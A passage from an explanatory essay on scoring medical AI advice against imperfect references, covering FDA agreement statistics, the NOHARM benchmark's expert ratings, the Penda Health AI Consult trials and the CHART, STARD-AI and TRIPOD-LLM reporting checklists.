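The FDA faced a similar problem with new diagnostic tests that have no accepted reference. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) tells manufacturers to use a reference standard if one exists. If using it on everyone is impractical, they should use it on some subjects and adjust the estimates. If none exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one, ideally before anyone collects samples. If that is also impossible, manufacturers should report the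 new test's agreement with another method and avoid the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity".

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated as before but reported under different names. *Positive percent agreement* is the share of cases the comparison method calls positive that the new test also calls positive, and *negative percent agreement* is the equivalent for negative cases. In the first example of patient messages, the model flagged 80 of the panel's 100 urgent messages, so its sensitivity of 80% is reported as a positive percent agreement of 80%. The result depends on which one is used as the comparison method. The panel flagged 80 of the 120 messages that the model flagged, so the panel's positive percent agreement with the model is 67%.

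The FDA discourages reporting overall agreement by itself, because it can be high even when positive or negative agreement is very low. It also warns against discarding unclear answers and suggests calculating the results twice, once counting them as positive and once as negative. Language models give many unclear answers, such as refusals or advice to ask a doctor. If eight of the 20 urgent messages the model failed to flag had received unclear answers, its positive agreement would be 88% with those answers counted as positive and 80% with them counted as negative.

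This guidance is not binding, and it applies to AI advice only by analogy because it covers medical tests with two possible results. Its distinction between accuracy and agreement is also less strict than it looks, because the guidance defines a reference standard as the "best available method", as established by opinion and practice in the medical, laboratory and regulatory communities. A panel's answers or a leading guideline might meet that definition even if they contain known errors. Obradović objects that manufacturers can then report "sensitivity" without correcting for those errors.

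Obradović also objects that agreement is not what most people want to know. This is a drawback, but calling the same number "accuracy" would not make it more informative. The FDA notes that when agreement is low, no statistical method can show whether the new test is better or worse than the comparison method. An evaluator needs further evidence, such as a fresh review of the trials, to decide which is better.

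### Panels that accept several answers

Many clinical questions have more than one good answer, and an answer key can list all of them. The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method is a systematic way to build such a list. Experts rate each possible action from 1 to 9 according to whether its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. Actions rated 7 to 9 are appropriate, those rated 4 to 6 uncertain, and those rated 1 to 3 inappropriate.

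*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used this method to build a benchmark from 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. Eight language models suggested possible actions for each case, and physicians condensed these into 4,249 options. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each option without seeing one another's ratings. They could also mark options as acceptable alternatives, such as two equivalent antibiotics.

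One patient is a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, but wants to continue treatment. The stronger of two sample plans is to cancel the next dose, consult her oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. The weaker plan is to go ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. Free-text plans like these contain many actions, and a model judge matches each action to the rated options.

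The ratings also determine how serious each error is. Omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 counts as potentially severe harm. The AI systems made such errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. Some of those may reflect strict grading, since the judge often counted an action as omitted if the plan only implied it.

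The three physicians' ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. This high figure leaves out the uncertain category, where more disagreement is likely. The benchmark also includes a case only if all its specialist reviewers approved both the case and the recommendations, so it contains fewer disputed cases than ordinary practice does. Most of the ratings came from specialists used to how academic medical centers work, and a panel from rural clinics or another country might rate some actions differently.

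### How a long list can hide poor advice

Accepting more answers makes a test easier to pass by guessing. Suppose each question has four options. Model A reliably picks the best answer on 80% of the questions, model B does so on 60%, and both choose at random on the rest. If only the best answer counts, they score 85% and 70%. If three of the four options count, they score 95% and 90%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to five.

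A free-text plan can also score well despite including many actions of doubtful value, because NOHARM gives actions rated as uncertain a low weight. A correctly recommended action rated 9 has a weight of 24, while an uncertain action apparently has a weight of one third. Consider a plan that contains the one essential action, rated 9, and ten uncertain tests. Its *precision*, the weighted share of its recommendations that are appropriate, would be 24 / (24 + 10/3), or 88%. The ten tests would therefore lower its precision by only 12 percentage points. Wu and colleagues told the raters to ignore financial costs, and they acknowledge that many wasteful actions fall into the uncertain category.

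Evaluators can publish how many options each question accepts and what score random guessing would achieve. They can report how often the model chose a top-rated action and how often it chose an acceptable one. They can also separate the results by how strongly the experts agreed.

When a dispute is about values, accepting several reference answers may still not be enough. Both "have a mammogram now" and "wait until 50" could be acceptable advice for a woman of 43, but a model that always recommends one without mentioning the other makes the choice for her. A better criterion would require the model to explain the trade-off and ask what matters to her.

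### Judging advice by what happens to patients

Patient outcomes can expose errors that every guideline and expert shares, as they did in the large trial of blood sugar control in intensive care. Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, show how hard it is to judge AI advice by patient outcomes. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship, provide most of the care there. AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reviews their notes during each visit and shows a red alert when it finds a serious problem.

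*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed records from the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI Consult group. When GPT-4.1 rated the records, the reductions were 19% and 22%. One possible reason for the larger reductions is that GPT-4.1 shares some of GPT-4o's preferences. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Employees of Penda and OpenAI carried out most of the study.

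A team led by outside researchers then ran a randomized trial of almost the same tool with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the effect was not significant (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

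Expert ratings again favored the tool. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that a panel considered the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with AI Consult. The better-rated plans may have made little difference to patients, or they may have helped in ways too small or too slow for the trial to detect. The trial can't show which explanation is right, but if it's the first, a benchmark based on expert ratings would overstate the value of the advice.

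Outcomes are a noisy measure of advice because most patients in primary care recover whatever advice they receive. Someone with a viral sore throat who takes an unnecessary antibiotic will usually get better, so the bad advice looks good. Serious failures are rare, so researchers need very large trials. Agweyu and colleagues designed theirs to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6% would take about 35,000 patients by the standard formula, or about 52,000 after allowing for the similarity of patients who see the same clinician. The trial team cites an estimate of more than 100,000 for still rarer events, such as deaths and hospital stays.

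An outcome also depends on much more than the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 visits with red alerts and judged 92% of the AI's recommendations to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them, partly followed 57.3%, and ignored the rest. Because the trial tested the advice together with the software and the clinicians' response to it, its results can't show whether any particular answer was right.

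Outcome trials also depend on expert judgment. In this trial, treatment failure included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, and two physicians decided whether each reported event qualified. Trials are also slow. This one enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and its results came out in June 2026, after developers had released newer models. Even so, the 14-day follow-up was too short to show the benefits of treating a condition such as high blood pressure. Outcome trials are therefore better suited to deciding whether a clinic should use an AI system than to grading benchmark answers.

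### What reporting guidelines require

Whichever method an evaluator chooses, readers need to know exactly what the reference was. Medical journals increasingly require authors to complete a reporting checklist, and three of these cover studies of AI advice or diagnosis.

The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. According to *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies*, its developers settled on 12 items with 39 subitems after consulting 531 clinicians, researchers and others. Under item 10a, as it appears in the checklist that Hubbleday, Patel and Bhargava completed for *Quality of Olfactory Dysfunction Information Across Digital Health Platforms*, authors should report the alignment between the chatbot's output and the "ground truth or reference standard". Authors could satisfy that item with a percentage, without giving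 the edition or country of the guideline they used as the reference.

Studies that follow CHART differ in how much they report about the reference. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, which tested advice on vegetarian and vegan diets, gives the dates and location of its queries and describes its reference answers. The date of a query shows which version of a chatbot was probably in use, but not whether the reference was current. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* links each of its 20 questions to a guideline and gives the guideline's identification number in PubMed, a database of medical papers. Readers can use the number to look up who issued the guideline and when.

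CHART also emphasizes archiving the responses, according to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*. Archiving is especially useful when guidance changes, because researchers can score the saved responses against a new answer key even after the company has withdrawn the model.

Under STARD 2015, the general reporting standard for diagnostic tests, authors should describe the reference standard "in sufficient details to allow replication", as Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Addressing the need for economic modelling*. STARD-AI is the version for tests that use AI. If the reference is a guideline, replication would in practice require naming its edition and issuing body. Xie and colleagues propose that authors also say when a reference is imperfect, explain how they dealt with its limitations, and report how an AI test's performance changes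 over time.

The third checklist, TRIPOD-LLM, covers medical studies of language models more broadly. McKinney and colleagues say it emphasizes transparency and the reporting of performance on specific tasks. Reporting a separate score for each country or guideline edition would fit that emphasis.

A disputed score would be much easier to interpret if it were reported with the guideline's issuing body, edition, date and country, and the measured error rate of the answer key. For the 100-question example, a report might read: "The model's answers matched the 2026 American guidelines on 90 questions and the 2026 European guidelines on 74. On the 70 questions where the guidelines agreed and had not changed, its answers matched them on 66. We have not checked the guidelines against newer trials."
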